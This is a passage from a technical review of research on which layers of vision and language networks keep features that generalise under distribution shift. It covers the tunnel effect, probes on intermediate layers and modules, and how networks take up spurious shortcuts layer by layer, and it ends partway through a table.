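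The compression resembles neural collapse, in which the last layer's vectors for all the training pictures of a class move towards their average. Meanwhile, the class averages spread out until they are equally far apart.

The OOD data in these experiments has new classes, and the probe is trained on labelled examples of them, so the results show what a layer retains for a new task. A network could lose the information that distinguishes a fire engine from a cement mixer and still recognise a drawing of a truck. The tunnel effect alone therefore doesn't explain why accuracy drops on sketches of familiar classes.

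### Which networks have a tunnel

CIFAR images are tiny and the datasets have few classes. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effect holds outside these conditions. They trained 64 networks, mostly on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and varied the resolution, architecture and training data. They then trained 8,604 linear probes and tested every network on eight OOD datasets.

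Masarczyk and colleagues had located the start of the tunnel by ID accuracy, which can be misleading. In one of the networks that Harun and colleagues trained, OOD accuracy began to fall at layer 9, but ID accuracy didn't reach 95% of its final value until layer 14. Their own main measure therefore uses OOD accuracy directly. It is the percentage of the best layer's OOD accuracy that remains at the end of the network,

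$$r = 100 \times \frac{a_p}{a_m},$$

where $a_m$ is the accuracy of the probe on the best layer and $a_p$ that of the probe on the penultimate layer, whose activations feed the network's own classifier. If the best probe scores 40% on a new dataset and the penultimate one 32%, then $r$ is 80%.

The table shows how $r$ changed in paired comparisons:

| Change to the network or its training | OOD accuracy retained |
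|---|---|
| Adding random crops and flips to the training pictures | 64.3% → 78.4% |
| Increasing the depth from 11 to 17 layers | 89.2% → 69.4% |
| Shrinking the picture in the first two stages | 84.4% → 64.9% |
| Replacing a 3 × 3 first filter with a 7 × 7 one | 76.7% → 66.7% |
| Raising the number of parameters per training picture from 75 to 168 | 87.2% → 62.8% |

The last two comparisons also change the architecture, so filter size and parameter count may not fully explain the drop. The number of classes mattered most in a joint analysis of all the variables. Spreading a fixed training set of 10,000 pictures over 100 classes instead of ten greatly weakened the tunnel, while adding more pictures per class made little difference. Higher resolution also helped. The choice between a ViT and a convolutional network mattered least.

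Of the 64 networks, 39 retained less than 80% of their best OOD accuracy, which Harun and colleagues class as a strong tunnel. Only four had practically no tunnel. But the researchers also examined eight widely used models that other teams had trained on the full ImageNet-1k. Most of these had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50s had a weak one. The researchers therefore revised the hypothesis and now propose that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data until it takes up the whole network.

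The two teams also got opposite results when a network learned a second task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, and measured how well a retrained classifier could recover the first task. It scored 74.4% using features from the end of the extractor and 56.1% using features from the end of the tunnel. Harun and colleagues ran a similar experiment with ResNet-18 on more varied data, two sets of 50 ImageNet classes. At full resolution, the classifier scored 52.5% without the tunnel and 57.2% with it.

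Architecture may matter more than these results suggest. In *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024) fine-tuned six pretrained networks on 15 classes and measured how well each layer separated five classes left out of the fine-tuning. In the ViT, the layers that separated these new classes best were in the first third of the network. In Swin, a transformer that processes images in stages, only the final stage separated them at all well. Yet Swin generalised worst of the six on CIFAR-100, where probes reached 67% on the new classes, compared with 90% for the ViT.

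The ViT result differs from that of Harun and colleagues, who found no tunnel in ViTs trained on ImageNet-1k. Perhaps 500 passes through just 15 classes were enough to create one. Training a broadly pretrained ViT on the seven classes of PACS could also create a tunnel.

### Replacing the last layer with an earlier one

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, brought the question closer to ordinary distribution shift. In their experiments the classes stay the same, and the pictures or the proportions of subgroups change. They took networks that other researchers had already trained and fitted a linear probe to each layer:

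$$\mathrm{ILC}_\ell(x) = W_\ell\, r_\ell(x) + b_\ell.$$

Here $r_\ell(x)$ is the activation of layer $\ell$ for picture $x$, and $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are the probe's weights and offsets. Using the probe as the classifier means discarding every layer after $\ell$. Uselis and Oh define the last layer as the one that feeds the network's original classifier (layer 8 in their ResNets) and call every earlier layer intermediate.

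They trained the classifiers in two ways. In the few-shot setting, the classifier learns from labelled OOD examples, which tests what information the layer contains. In the zero-shot setting, it learns only from the ID data the network was trained on, which is a harder test because those data still contain the shortcut.

The largest gains came on datasets with a shortcut. Besides Waterbirds, Uselis and Oh used CelebA, in which the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities and blond men are rare, and MultiCelebA, a variant with several shortcuts at once. The table gives worst-group accuracy for ResNets, in per cent. In its last two columns, the classifiers learned from held-out data in which all subgroups were equally common:

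| Dataset | ID data, last layer | ID data, best intermediate layer | Balanced data, last layer | Balanced data, best intermediate layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4 | 87.1 | 92.9 | 93.0 |
| CelebA | 56.0 | 82.0 | 88.6 | 89.7 |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8 | 46.0 | 76.4 | 79.6 |

With ID data alone, moving the new classifier from the last layer to an earlier one raises worst-group accuracy by 8 points on Waterbirds and by about 25 on the other two datasets. The network's original classifier scores lower than a new one on the last layer, at 74.9% on Waterbirds and 46.9% on CelebA. The best intermediate layer is competitive with methods that retrain the whole network. Just Train Twice, which gives more weight to examples that a first model got wrong, reaches 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. Correct-N-Contrast, a contrastive method, reaches 88.5% and 88.8%.

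But the last two columns are evidence against the idea that the last layer has discarded the relevant features. Given balanced training data, a classifier on the last layer of the Waterbirds network reaches 92.9%, almost the same as on the best intermediate layer, so the shape of the bird must still be readable there. The classifier fails when it has to learn from ID data which features to use. On these datasets, then, the last layer keeps the core feature but makes the shortcut easier to learn.

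Balanced data are often scarce, and an intermediate layer makes better use of a few examples. With at most 3% of the held-out data, its advantage was 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27 on MultiCelebA.

Some networks do seem to lose information. In Colored MNIST, the task is to tell if a handwritten digit is 5 or higher, and during training the digit's colour predicts the label better than its shape does. At test time, colour doesn't help predict the label. Even when trained on plenty of OOD examples, a classifier using the features from ResNet-18's last layer scored 16.8 points lower than one using the best intermediate layer. On CIFAR-10-C, the set of corrupted pictures, the gap was 6.3 points.

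Uselis and Oh ruled out two simple explanations for the gap on corrupted pictures. The first was that early layers in a convolutional network give a probe more numbers to use. Layer 6 of their ResNet-18 has 4,096 and layer 8 has 512, but after they reduced every layer to 512, layer 6 still scored higher, at 74.6% against 69.9%. The second was that the last layer holds the information in a form that a linear probe can't read. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network didn't recover what was missing, as it raised the last layer's accuracy by less than a point.

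### How far apart training and test pictures lie

Why would a classifier that learns from ID data transfer better from an earlier layer? Uselis and Oh suggest that the activations there change less under distribution shift. They compare the distance between training and test pictures with the distance among the training pictures themselves. For two sets of pictures $\mathcal{D}_1$ and $\mathcal{D}_2$, the average squared distance in layer $\ell$ is

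$$\mathrm{dist}_\ell(\mathcal{D}_1, \mathcal{D}_2) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_1||\mathcal{D}_2|} \sum_{i,j} \big\| r_\ell(x_i^{(1)}) - r_\ell(x_j^{(2)}) \big\|^2,$$

and the layer's sensitivity for a subgroup $g$, such as blond men, is

$$\mathrm{sens}_\ell = \left| 1 - \frac{\mathrm{dist}_\ell(\text{train}_g, \text{test}_g)}{\mathrm{dist}_\ell(\text{train}_g, \text{train}_g)} \right|.$$

A score of 0 means that test pictures are, on average, as far from the training pictures as the training pictures are from one another. If the average squared distance is 10 among the training pictures and 15 between training and test pictures, the score is 0.5.

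On CelebA and MultiCelebA, the intermediate layers had low scores for every subgroup, but the scores of rare subgroups were much higher in the last layer. Corrupted CIFAR images gave a similar pattern. In a related analysis, layers whose activations changed more under corruption also had lower OOD accuracy.

For rare subgroups, however, the score may have little to do with distribution shift. The training and test sets contain the same kind of pictures of blond men, and only their share of the data changes. If the two sets of pictures lie far apart in the last layer, the most likely reason is that the network memorised the few blond men it trained on. Uselis and Oh also mention memorisation as a possible cause. It would explain the zero-shot results well. The last layer already puts the memorised pictures in the right class, so a new classifier can fit them without using any feature that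 works for other blond men. In an earlier layer, where the network hasn't yet separated the memorised pictures, the classifier has to find a feature that they share.

A low score alone also doesn't make a layer useful. A layer that responds only to a picture's average brightness could score close to 0 for every subgroup and still carry no information about hair colour.

### Choosing the layer

The zero-shot classifiers are not trained on OOD data, but Uselis and Oh used labelled OOD examples to pick the best layer. For the ImageNet variants, which are small, they picked it on the test images themselves, so those gains are upper limits. ID data can't replace the labelled OOD examples, because ID accuracy is almost always highest at or near the last layer, which this method is meant to avoid.

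Using a fixed layer works fairly well for ResNets. Layer 7 consistently beat layer 8, and on Waterbirds it reached 86.7% in the zero-shot setting, nearly the full gain. On CelebA, layer 5 reached 80.6%. Otherwise the best layer varies, and for the same kind of corruption it often differed between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, even with the same architecture.

Using an intermediate layer instead of the last one helps ViTs much less than ResNets. With plenty of OOD examples to learn from, the best intermediate layer of a ViT beat the last one by 1.1 points on Colored MNIST and 1.3 on CIFAR-10-C, but fell 0.2 points short on CIFAR-100-C. ResNets gained 16.8, 6.3 and 1.6 points on the same datasets.

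Changes of style, the closest match to PACS, also produced small zero-shot gains. The gains were about 2 points for silhouettes and for pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and 0.34 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. Picking the best of several layers on the test data could produce a gain of 0.34 points by chance. The case against late layers is therefore much stronger for ResNets with shortcuts than for ViTs under a change of style.

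### Layers and modules in larger models

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 144,000 probe evaluations, nearly 90,000 of them on vision models. The evaluations used 15 pretrained transformers from four families, with 22 million to 7 billion parameters. The ViTs were trained on labelled images, DINOv2 and DINOv3 on unlabelled ones, and AIMv2 by generating images and their captions piece by piece. The 18 test datasets include flowers, pets, doodles and microscope images of cells.

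Earlier studies mostly probed the residual stream at the end of each layer. Odonnat and colleagues also probed inside the layers, at eight places in each: the two rescaling steps, the attention module, the three stages of the feedforward module, and the residual stream after each of its two additions. They compared every location with the residual stream at the end of the last layer, which is what people usually probe. With $\mathrm{acc}(\ell, m)$ for the accuracy of a probe on module $m$ in layer $\ell$, $L$ for the last layer and $\mathrm{res}$ for the residual stream at the end of a layer, the gain is

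$$g(\ell, m) = \mathrm{acc}(\ell, m) - \mathrm{acc}(L, \mathrm{res}).$$

They then calculated the best gain from changing only the layer, only the module, or both:

$$G_{\text{layer}} = \max_\ell g(\ell, \mathrm{res}), \qquad G_{\text{module}} = \max_m g(L, m), \qquad G_{\text{joint}} = \max_{\ell, m} g(\ell, m).$$

In the vision models, changing the module within the last layer generally helped more than moving to an earlier layer, and the gains reached 10 points when both could vary. This suggests that generalisation isn't simply lost with depth, because changing the layer should then have helped more than changing the module.

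The best module was usually the activation inside the feedforward network. This network expands each patch's vector, typically to four times its length, applies a simple nonlinear function to every number, and shrinks the result back. The activation is the long vector just before the shrinking. It was best for 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 5.9% for the residual stream at the end of a layer. The activation in the last layer was the most successful single location.

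The table shows results for the four models with 307 million parameters. Each cell gives the accuracy of the usual probe in per cent, then the gain from the last layer's activation, then the gain from the best location anywhere in the network:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | Sketches | Doodles | Average of all 18 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 94.9 / +0.8 / +1.2 | 45.1 / +3.4 / +7.3 | 43.5 / +0.8 / +4.1 | 66.0 / +2.3 / +4.4 |
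| DINOv2 | 99.0 / +0.1 / +0.1 | 73.9 / +2.8 / +2.8 | 59.6 / +3.5 / +8.4 | 78.0 / +1.3 / +2.4 |
| DINOv3 | 98.8 / +0.1 / +0.1 | 77.4 / +1.4 / +1.4 | 61.0 / +2.3 / +7.0 | 79.8 / +0.4 / +1.7 |
| AIMv2 | 98.1 / +0.1 / +0.3 | 79.4 / +1.0 / +1.0 | 60.7 / +2.0 / +6.9 | 79.4 / +0.7 / +1.8 |

On sketches, three of the four models do best with the last layer's activation. On doodles from the Quickdraw dataset, which are cruder than sketches, earlier layers add several points in all four models. How much a model loses in its late layers seems to depend on how different the pictures are from its training data.

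Across all 270 combinations, probing the last layer's activation recovered 42% of the best possible gain. Probing the residual stream at its best layer recovered 32%, and probing the activation at its best layer recovered 78%. The choice of layer therefore matters, but it matters more when the probe reads the activation instead of the residual stream.

The success of the activation suggests that some of the information deep layers seem to discard is probably still in the last layer, but harder for a linear probe to read. The network computes the activation from the residual stream in the middle of the same layer, so the activation can't contain information that the stream lacks at that point. It only puts that information in a longer, nonlinear form that suits a linear probe.

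### Gains on harder data

The larger study's most direct evidence against late layers is the relationship between the gains and distribution shift. Odonnat and colleagues define a dataset's transfer difficulty as the usual probe's average error across all 15 models. The best possible gain tended to be larger on more difficult datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.87 between gain and difficulty.

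That correlation is partly a matter of arithmetic, because a probe that already scores 99% can't gain more than one point. For the ViT with 307 million parameters, the pattern reverses if we measure the gain as a share of the remaining errors. A gain of 5.4 points on pictures of flowers removes more than half of the errors, while a gain of 7.2 points on infographics removes less than a tenth. Difficulty also depends on more than distribution shift, including the number of classes, which is 1,139 in the hardest dataset and ten in CIFAR-10.

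A test with corrupted pictures avoids most of these problems. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and tested them on five kinds of corruption at three strengths. Only the corruption varied, while the classes and the number of training pictures stayed the same. As the corruption got stronger, the best layer's gain over the last layer grew, and the best layer moved earlier. The gain could have grown because there was more room for improvement, but that doesn't explain why the best layer would move.

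Odonnat and colleagues also compared a ViT before and after further training on a target dataset. Before this training, intermediate layers gave the best results on strongly corrupted pictures, while the last layer still did well on flowers and clean CIFAR-10 pictures. After the network had trained on the corrupted pictures, probe accuracy rose steadily with depth up to the final layers. Deep layers can therefore represent corrupted pictures if the network has trained on them. They adapt to the data the network last trained on, which helps only if the new pictures resemble that data.

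The gains also shrank as the amount of pretraining increased. The best location removed 15.7% of the errors for the ViTs, which had processed the fewest image patches, and 7.6% for DINOv3, which had processed the most. DINOv2 and AIMv2 fell in between and followed the same trend. Model size had no significant effect. This fits the finding by Harun and colleagues that diverse training data weaken the tunnel, but the cause remains uncertain because the four model families also differ in architecture, training method and data quality.

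An earlier and smaller version of the study, *Layer by layer, module by module*, called distribution shift "the primary cause" of the deeper layers' poorer results. The larger version describes its findings as observational and lists several possible confounders. This more cautious wording seems right for the comparison between datasets, but the corruption experiment varies the shift while holding the model and the classes fixed.

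### The same probes in language models

The remaining 54,000 or so evaluations cover nine language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 families. The probes classified texts in 24 tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic or judging the sentiment of a review, in 31 languages. They learned from only 8 to 16 examples per label.

Depth matters more here than in the vision models. For eight of the nine models, changing the layer helped at least as much as changing the module in the last layer. The best locations were 50% to 70% of the way through the network, and in almost every model the best module was the second rescaling step, which prepares the residual stream for the feedforward module. Probing that step at 60% depth improved all nine models, by 2.4 points on average, and recovered 86% of the best possible gain. Probing the residual stream at the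 same depth gained only about half a point on average and lowered the score of the smallest Llama model by 1.1 points.

Rescaling adds no information and doesn't change the vector's length, so the difference between the two modules probably comes mostly from how the information is arranged, as with the activation in vision models.

A probe for topic or sentiment probably does better with a language model's earlier layers because the last layers have to produce the next word, which is a different task. Odonnat and colleagues did not vary how far the texts differed from the models' training data, so the language results don't show that late layers fail under distribution shift.

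### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Intermediate layers can also help detect pictures that belong to none of the known classes. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, found that a single intermediate layer rarely beats the last one at this task, but combining the last layer with a few well-chosen earlier ones can help a good deal. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, their method cut the share of unfamiliar pictures wrongly accepted from 45.6% to 29.0% for one version of CLIP. CLIP models benefited most, while supervised ViTs barely improved.

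Detecting unfamiliar images and classifying them can even favour opposite layers. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compares the encoder of a network trained on ImageNet-100 with the projector that follows it. In one version of the network, the projector is strongly collapsed and the encoder is not. Averaged over eight new datasets, a classifier had an error rate of 84.4% when it used the projector's output and 57.4% when it used the encoder's. For detection, the projector did better, with an error of 69.5% compared with 90.6% for the encoder. Tight clusters of familiar classes make it easier to notice an image that fits none of them, but they leave little information about what that image shows.

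## Early layers take in shortcuts and late layers lose the real features

Probes and ablations examine a network after training, so they can find a shortcut in a layer without showing how it got there. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained some layers of a network on data with a shortcut and the others on data without it, then measured how much accuracy each combination lost. More than one part of the network contributed to the loss. In their account, earlier layers take in the shortcut, and later layers then stop using the features that would still work without it.

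### Two networks trained in parallel

The method needs two versions of the same training set. In the clean version, the shortcut is present but doesn't help predict the class. For example, every CIFAR-10 picture gets a randomly chosen handwritten digit in its corner. In the skewed version, the digit nearly always matches the class, so almost every ship has an 8.

The simplest way to test the early layers would be to train a network on clean data, freeze those layers and retrain the rest on skewed data. But the retrained layers would then adapt to finished features, whereas in ordinary training all layers change together. Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore train two networks in parallel from the same initial weights. Each training step has three parts:

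1. The first network, called the anchor, updates all its layers on a batch of clean pictures.
2. The second network processes the skewed versions of the same pictures, but updates only the layers chosen for skewed training.
3. The algorithm copies the anchor's new weights into the second network's other layers.

The second network is a hybrid in which some layers have learned only from clean data and the rest only from skewed data, with the same number of updates and the same settings. For the opposite hybrid, the anchor trains on skewed data and the chosen layers of the second network train on clean data.

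### Encoding and forgetting

All the networks take the same clean test, in which following the shortcut doesn't help. Write $E(c,s)$ for the test error of a hybrid whose early layers learned from clean data and whose late layers learned from skewed data, and $E(s,c)$ for the reverse. The total damage from the shortcut is $E(s,s) - E(c,c)$, and there are two ways to split it:

$$E(s,s) - E(c,c) = \underbrace{E(s,s) - E(c,s)}_{\text{encoding by early layers}} + \underbrace{E(c,s) - E(c,c)}_{\text{underuse by late layers}}$$

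$$E(s,s) - E(c,c) = \underbrace{E(s,c) - E(c,c)}_{\text{forgetting by early layers}} + \underbrace{E(s,s) - E(s,c)}_{\text{amplification by late layers}}$$

Spurious feature encoding is the damage that disappears if the early layers train on clean data and the late layers on skewed data. Core feature forgetting is the damage that remains if the early layers train on skewed data and the late layers on clean data. The other two terms are the remainders, which Tsoy and Konstantinov call the underutilisation of core features and the amplification of spurious ones.

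Here are four invented error rates:

| Early layers | Late layers | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 4% |
| Skewed | Skewed | 24% |
| Clean | Skewed | 8% |
| Skewed | Clean | 10% |

The total damage is 20 points. The early layers' encoding accounts for 24 − 8 = 16 points, or 80% of it. Their forgetting accounts for 10 − 4 = 6 points, or 30%, which leaves 70% for the late layers. Encoding happens mostly early and forgetting mostly late, but this means only that clean early layers would have prevented 80% of the damage and clean late layers 70%. Both figures can be high because having either set of layers clean is nearly enough on its own.

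For a network with more than two parts, Tsoy and Konstantinov move the boundary between early and late through the network one block at a time. If $\mathrm{enc}_{0:i}$ is the encoding by all blocks before block $i$, then that block's share is

$$\frac{\mathrm{enc}_{0:i+1} - \mathrm{enc}_{0:i}}{E(s,s) - E(c,c)},$$

and the formula for forgetting has the same form. The shares add up to 100% by construction, because the boundary eventually passes through the whole network.

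### The shortcuts and the networks

The experiments use a different shortcut for each of three datasets. In CIFAR-10, it is a digit, added as a strong or weak watermark of 10 by 10 pixels in the corner of the picture. In Waterbirds, it is the background. In CelebA, where the task is to identify blond hair, it is gender, because nearly all the blond people in the skewed data are women and nearly all the others are men. A "common" shortcut holds in 127 of every 128 training pictures, and a "rare" one holds in 15 of every 16, or almost 94%.

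Tsoy and Konstantinov tested three convolutional networks (VGG-11, ResNet-18 and the more modern ConvNeXt-T) and DeiT-Ti, a small ViT. They divided each network into six blocks. Block 0 is the initial convolutional layer, which in DeiT-Ti turns image patches into vectors, and block 5 is the final linear classifier. In DeiT-Ti, blocks 1 to 4 have three transformer layers each. Most of the results come from networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned, with five runs per setting.

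The shortcuts raised error considerably. With the strong, common watermark, DeiT-Ti's error on the clean test rose from 3.4% to 17.5% and VGG-11's from 7.2% to 52.4%. DeiT-Ti's error rose from 2.0% to 19.9% on Waterbirds and from 5.8% to 20.4% on CelebA.

### No single block explains the failure

Keeping a single block clean while training every other block on skewed data never prevented all the damage, which suggests that no one block is responsible for it. Keeping block 3 of ConvNeXt-T clean came closest, preventing 76% of the damage on CIFAR-10 and 78% on Waterbirds. That block contains half of the network's main processing units, so its size may partly explain the result.

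The contributions of single blocks also don't add up to 100%. For DeiT-Ti on CIFAR-10, the six encoding contributions sum to 151% and the six forgetting contributions to only 3%. The first sum is probably so high because several blocks have to pass on the digit, so keeping any one of them clean interrupts the digit's path, and measuring the blocks separately counts the same damage several times. The second sum is low because a network can compensate for one block from a skewed network if all its other blocks train on clean data.

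A clean block can even raise the error. On CelebA, the error was 21.3% for fully skewed VGG-11 networks and 32.5% for otherwise skewed networks with a clean block 4, which gives the block an encoding contribution of −73%. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that the clean block passed on the gender cue poorly, so the blocks around it mixed the cue with the core features and damaged those features. For their main results, they therefore move the boundary through the network instead of changing one block at a time.

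### Encoding comes before forgetting

The table shows each block's share of encoding and forgetting in the fine-tuned DeiT-Ti, in per cent, for common shortcuts:

| Shortcut | Measure | Block 0 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Encoding | 1.1 | 40.3 | 39.5 | 15.1 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Background | Encoding | 1.2 | 19.1 | 30.3 | 24.6 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
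| Gender | Encoding | 2.0 | 5.1 | 8.7 | 18.5 | 58.9 | 7.2 |
| Watermark | Forgetting | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 11.0 | 80.6 |
| Background | Forgetting | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 23.0 | 68.6 |
| Gender | Forgetting | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 10.9 | 84.7 |

In all four architectures, shortcut encoding happens in shallower layers than the forgetting of real features. The last layer accounts for 67% to 88% of forgetting across the twelve combinations of architecture and dataset. The experiment doesn't measure which process happens earlier in training.

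The word "forgetting" is misleading for the last layer, which is only a linear classifier. Training this layer alone on clean data prevents 80.6% of the damage, even though all the blocks below it learned from watermarked pictures. Those blocks must still carry most of the information about the objects, and the last layer has learned to give it too little weight. This agrees with what Uselis and Oh found on Waterbirds, where a new classifier trained on balanced data did almost as well on the last layer as on an earlier one. At most 12% to 33% of the damage comes from core features that the earlier blocks have lost or left in a form that a linear classifier can't use.

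The last layer also does little harm unless the earlier blocks pass it a shortcut. When blocks 0 to 4 were clean and only the last layer was trained on skewed data, almost none of the damage remained on CIFAR-10 or Waterbirds, and at most 17.5% remained on CelebA. A second test used pictures watermarked with a digit that always identifies the class. The fully skewed DeiT-Ti had an error of 0.3%, but with blocks 0 to 4 clean the error was 3.4%, the same as for a fully clean network. Clean training had evidently removed the digit from the features that reach the classifier, or at least left it in a form that a linear classifier can't use.

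For DeiT-Ti, the published shares imply that keeping either blocks 0 to 2 or only the last layer clean would reduce the error on CIFAR-10 from 17.5% to about 6%. The shortcut needs both early blocks that pass on the digit and a classifier that relies on it.

The test error also can't cleanly separate the two processes. A network can misclassify a ship because it follows a misleading digit or because it can't recognise ships, and the test error counts both the same way. The last layer's share of forgetting is, by definition, identical to its amplification of the spurious feature. Testing the same networks on pictures without any digit would help to tell the two processes apart.

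### Encoding moves with the shortcut

In DeiT-Ti, blocks 1 and 2 account for 80% of the encoding of the watermark, while block 4 accounts for 59% of the encoding of gender. The background falls between them and is spread over four blocks. The watermark is probably encoded earlier than gender because a digit is a simple shape in a fixed place, whereas recognising gender requires combining many features of a face.

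Where a network encodes the watermark also depends on its architecture. All three convolutional networks encode it mainly in block 3, with shares from 46% to 72%. Tsoy and Konstantinov enlarged the pictures to 224 by 224 pixels before training, which makes the digit about 70 pixels wide. That is too large for the window of an early convolutional unit, but a ViT's attention can span it.

Their earlier workshop paper, *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features* (2025), found that how strongly a shortcut affects deeper layers also depends on how it relates to the classes. In convolutional networks, a patch affected deeper layers more when it appeared on every picture of a class than when it appeared on only some, and more when it was tied to a single class than when it was not.

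Medical images give similar evidence from a different method. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) trained ResNet-18 to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, with or without a shortcut that perfectly matched the diagnosis. They attached a probe to each layer and measured the probe's confidence. When the shortcut was faint noise over the whole picture, the probes became extremely overconfident in the earliest layers. When it was a small square, they became strongly overconfident only in later layers. The probes show where a shortcut becomes easy to read, but a probe may find noise in the first layer even if the rest of the network doesn't use it.

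In audio models, features at every depth can carry a shortcut. *SpurAudio* (2026) tests classifiers that learn new sounds from a few examples with misleading background noise. In a small convolutional network, changing the backgrounds lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points even with features from the first layer. In a deeper network that learned from five examples per class, accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points with features from the first block and by about 10 points with features from the end of the network.

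### Pretraining and the first layer

In the fine-tuned networks, block 0 accounts for no more than 7% of encoding. The shortcut still has to pass through the first layer, but the method measures only how much it matters that a block trained on skewed instead of clean data. A pretrained first layer already detects edges and colours, and fine-tuning on either kind of data probably changes it very little, so its share can be close to zero even if it passes on the digit perfectly well.

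Training from scratch supports this reading for the ViT. Without pretraining, block 0 of DeiT-Ti accounts for 24% of the encoding for the strong watermark, 75% for the weak one and 20% for gender. Convolutional networks change less consistently. Their first layer still contributes almost nothing on CIFAR-10, but in ResNet-18 its share on Waterbirds rises from 7% to 17%. Shortcuts also do more damage without pretraining. With the strong, common watermark, ResNet-18's error is 48.4% when trained from scratch and 25.3% when fine-tuned.

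### What the variation depends on

Tsoy and Konstantinov calculated how much of the variation in the blocks' shares each factor explains. For the fine-tuned networks, the figures are:

| Factor | Encoding | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 45.7% | 14.7% |
| Architecture | 26.3% | 9.1% |
| Frequency of the shortcut | 0.4% | 21.0% |
| Optimiser | 3.3% | 33.5% |

The dataset and architecture largely determine where a network encodes a shortcut. Frequency and the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, matter more for forgetting. The latest version of the paper, from November 2025, gives two sets of figures for these effects. In the introduction, dataset and architecture jointly explain 87.0% of the variation in encoding, and frequency and optimiser jointly explain 62.3% of the variation in forgetting. In the results section, the figures are 83.8% and 57.0%. The introduction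 may not have been updated after a revision, but the conclusion is the same with either set.

In DeiT-Ti on CIFAR-10, more of the forgetting happens in the last layer when the shortcut is more frequent. The last layer's share rises from 63.7% for the rare watermark to 80.6% for the common one with the AdamW optimiser, and from 71.6% to 84.5% with SGD. The core features add less to a classifier's accuracy when the shortcut almost never fails. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves an extreme case for a two-layer network. The shortcut there is a simple linear feature, while the real rule is a harder combination of two inputs, and the shortcut dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

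The finding about optimisers doesn't hold for networks trained from scratch. In those networks, the optimiser explains only 2.1% of the variation in forgetting and frequency explains 4.6%, while dataset and architecture together explain 51.8%. The factors that explain encoding stay much the same.

### Predicting which changes to training will help

If the measures identify the right blocks, they should help predict which blocks to train differently. Tsoy and Konstantinov retrained three of the architectures on skewed data, multiplying or dividing the learning rate by 3, or the weight decay by 10, in one block or two neighbouring blocks. In a separate experiment, they froze all blocks but one for most of the training. They then fitted a regression to see how well encoding and forgetting accounted for the accuracy regained on clean data.

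| Change | Cases | R² of the regression | Measures significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | 99 | 0.36 | Yes |
| Lower learning rate | 99 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Higher weight decay | 99 | 0.07 | No |
| Lower weight decay | 99 | 0.05 | No |
| Freezing all blocks but one | 54 | 0.32 | Yes |

The R² values overstate what the encoding and forgetting measures contribute, because the regressions also include terms for the first and last layers. If the significance tests are standard, the two measures add about 0.18 to R² for higher learning rates and 0.22 for lower ones. For freezing, they account for nearly all of the R² of 0.32.

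A higher learning rate tended to help in blocks with much forgetting and hurt in blocks with much encoding, while a lower rate did the opposite. The last layer is an exception because its separate term in the regression roughly cancels the effect of its high forgetting share. Barsbey (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, reports that large rates consistently make networks more robust to shortcuts. The layer-wise results suggest that some blocks would do better with a smaller rate, so it may be possible to improve on the common advice to use one high learning rate.

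This prediction is modest because the regression was fitted to the same cases it was used to explain, all of which come from nine combinations of dataset and architecture. A stronger test would predict the best block for a dataset left out of the regression. The measures also require a clean version of the training data, which an engineer could train on instead.

### Artificial shortcuts and small models

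Tsoy and Konstantinov constructed or strengthened all their shortcuts because they needed matching clean and skewed data. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) examines a shortcut found in real data. In a collection of skin photographs, nearly half of the benign training images contain a coloured calibration patch and none of the malignant ones do. When Le and colleagues inserted patches into malignant test images, ResNet-18 classified only 37% of them correctly, and a ViT-Base only 16%.

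Their results also suggest that this shortcut has no single location. They searched ResNet-18 for connections that it needed only for benign images with a patch, and removed them. Accuracy on malignant images without a patch then fell from 57% to about 49%, so some connections that carried the patch also helped to recognise cancer. In the ViT, several attention heads in the tenth of its twelve layers focused on the patch even when processing part of the lesion. Retraining only the last layer of ResNet-18 raised its worst-group accuracy from 37% to 71%, but its neurons focused on the patch as much as before.

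Another limitation is that the four networks are small, with roughly 6 to 28 million parameters, compared with 86 million in the ViT-Base networks that *Inside-Out* examines, and six blocks give only a coarse map. The test pictures also come from the same source as the training pictures, and only the relation between the shortcut and the label changes, so the results don't show which layers cause errors when the style changes, such as when a photograph classifier is tested on sketches.

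### Whether failures start in shallow layers

The parallel-training experiment gives the claim that failures start in shallow layers its best causal support so far, but only for some combinations of network and shortcut. These are the shares of encoding in blocks 0 to 2, the first half of each fine-tuned network:

| Architecture | Watermark | Background | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
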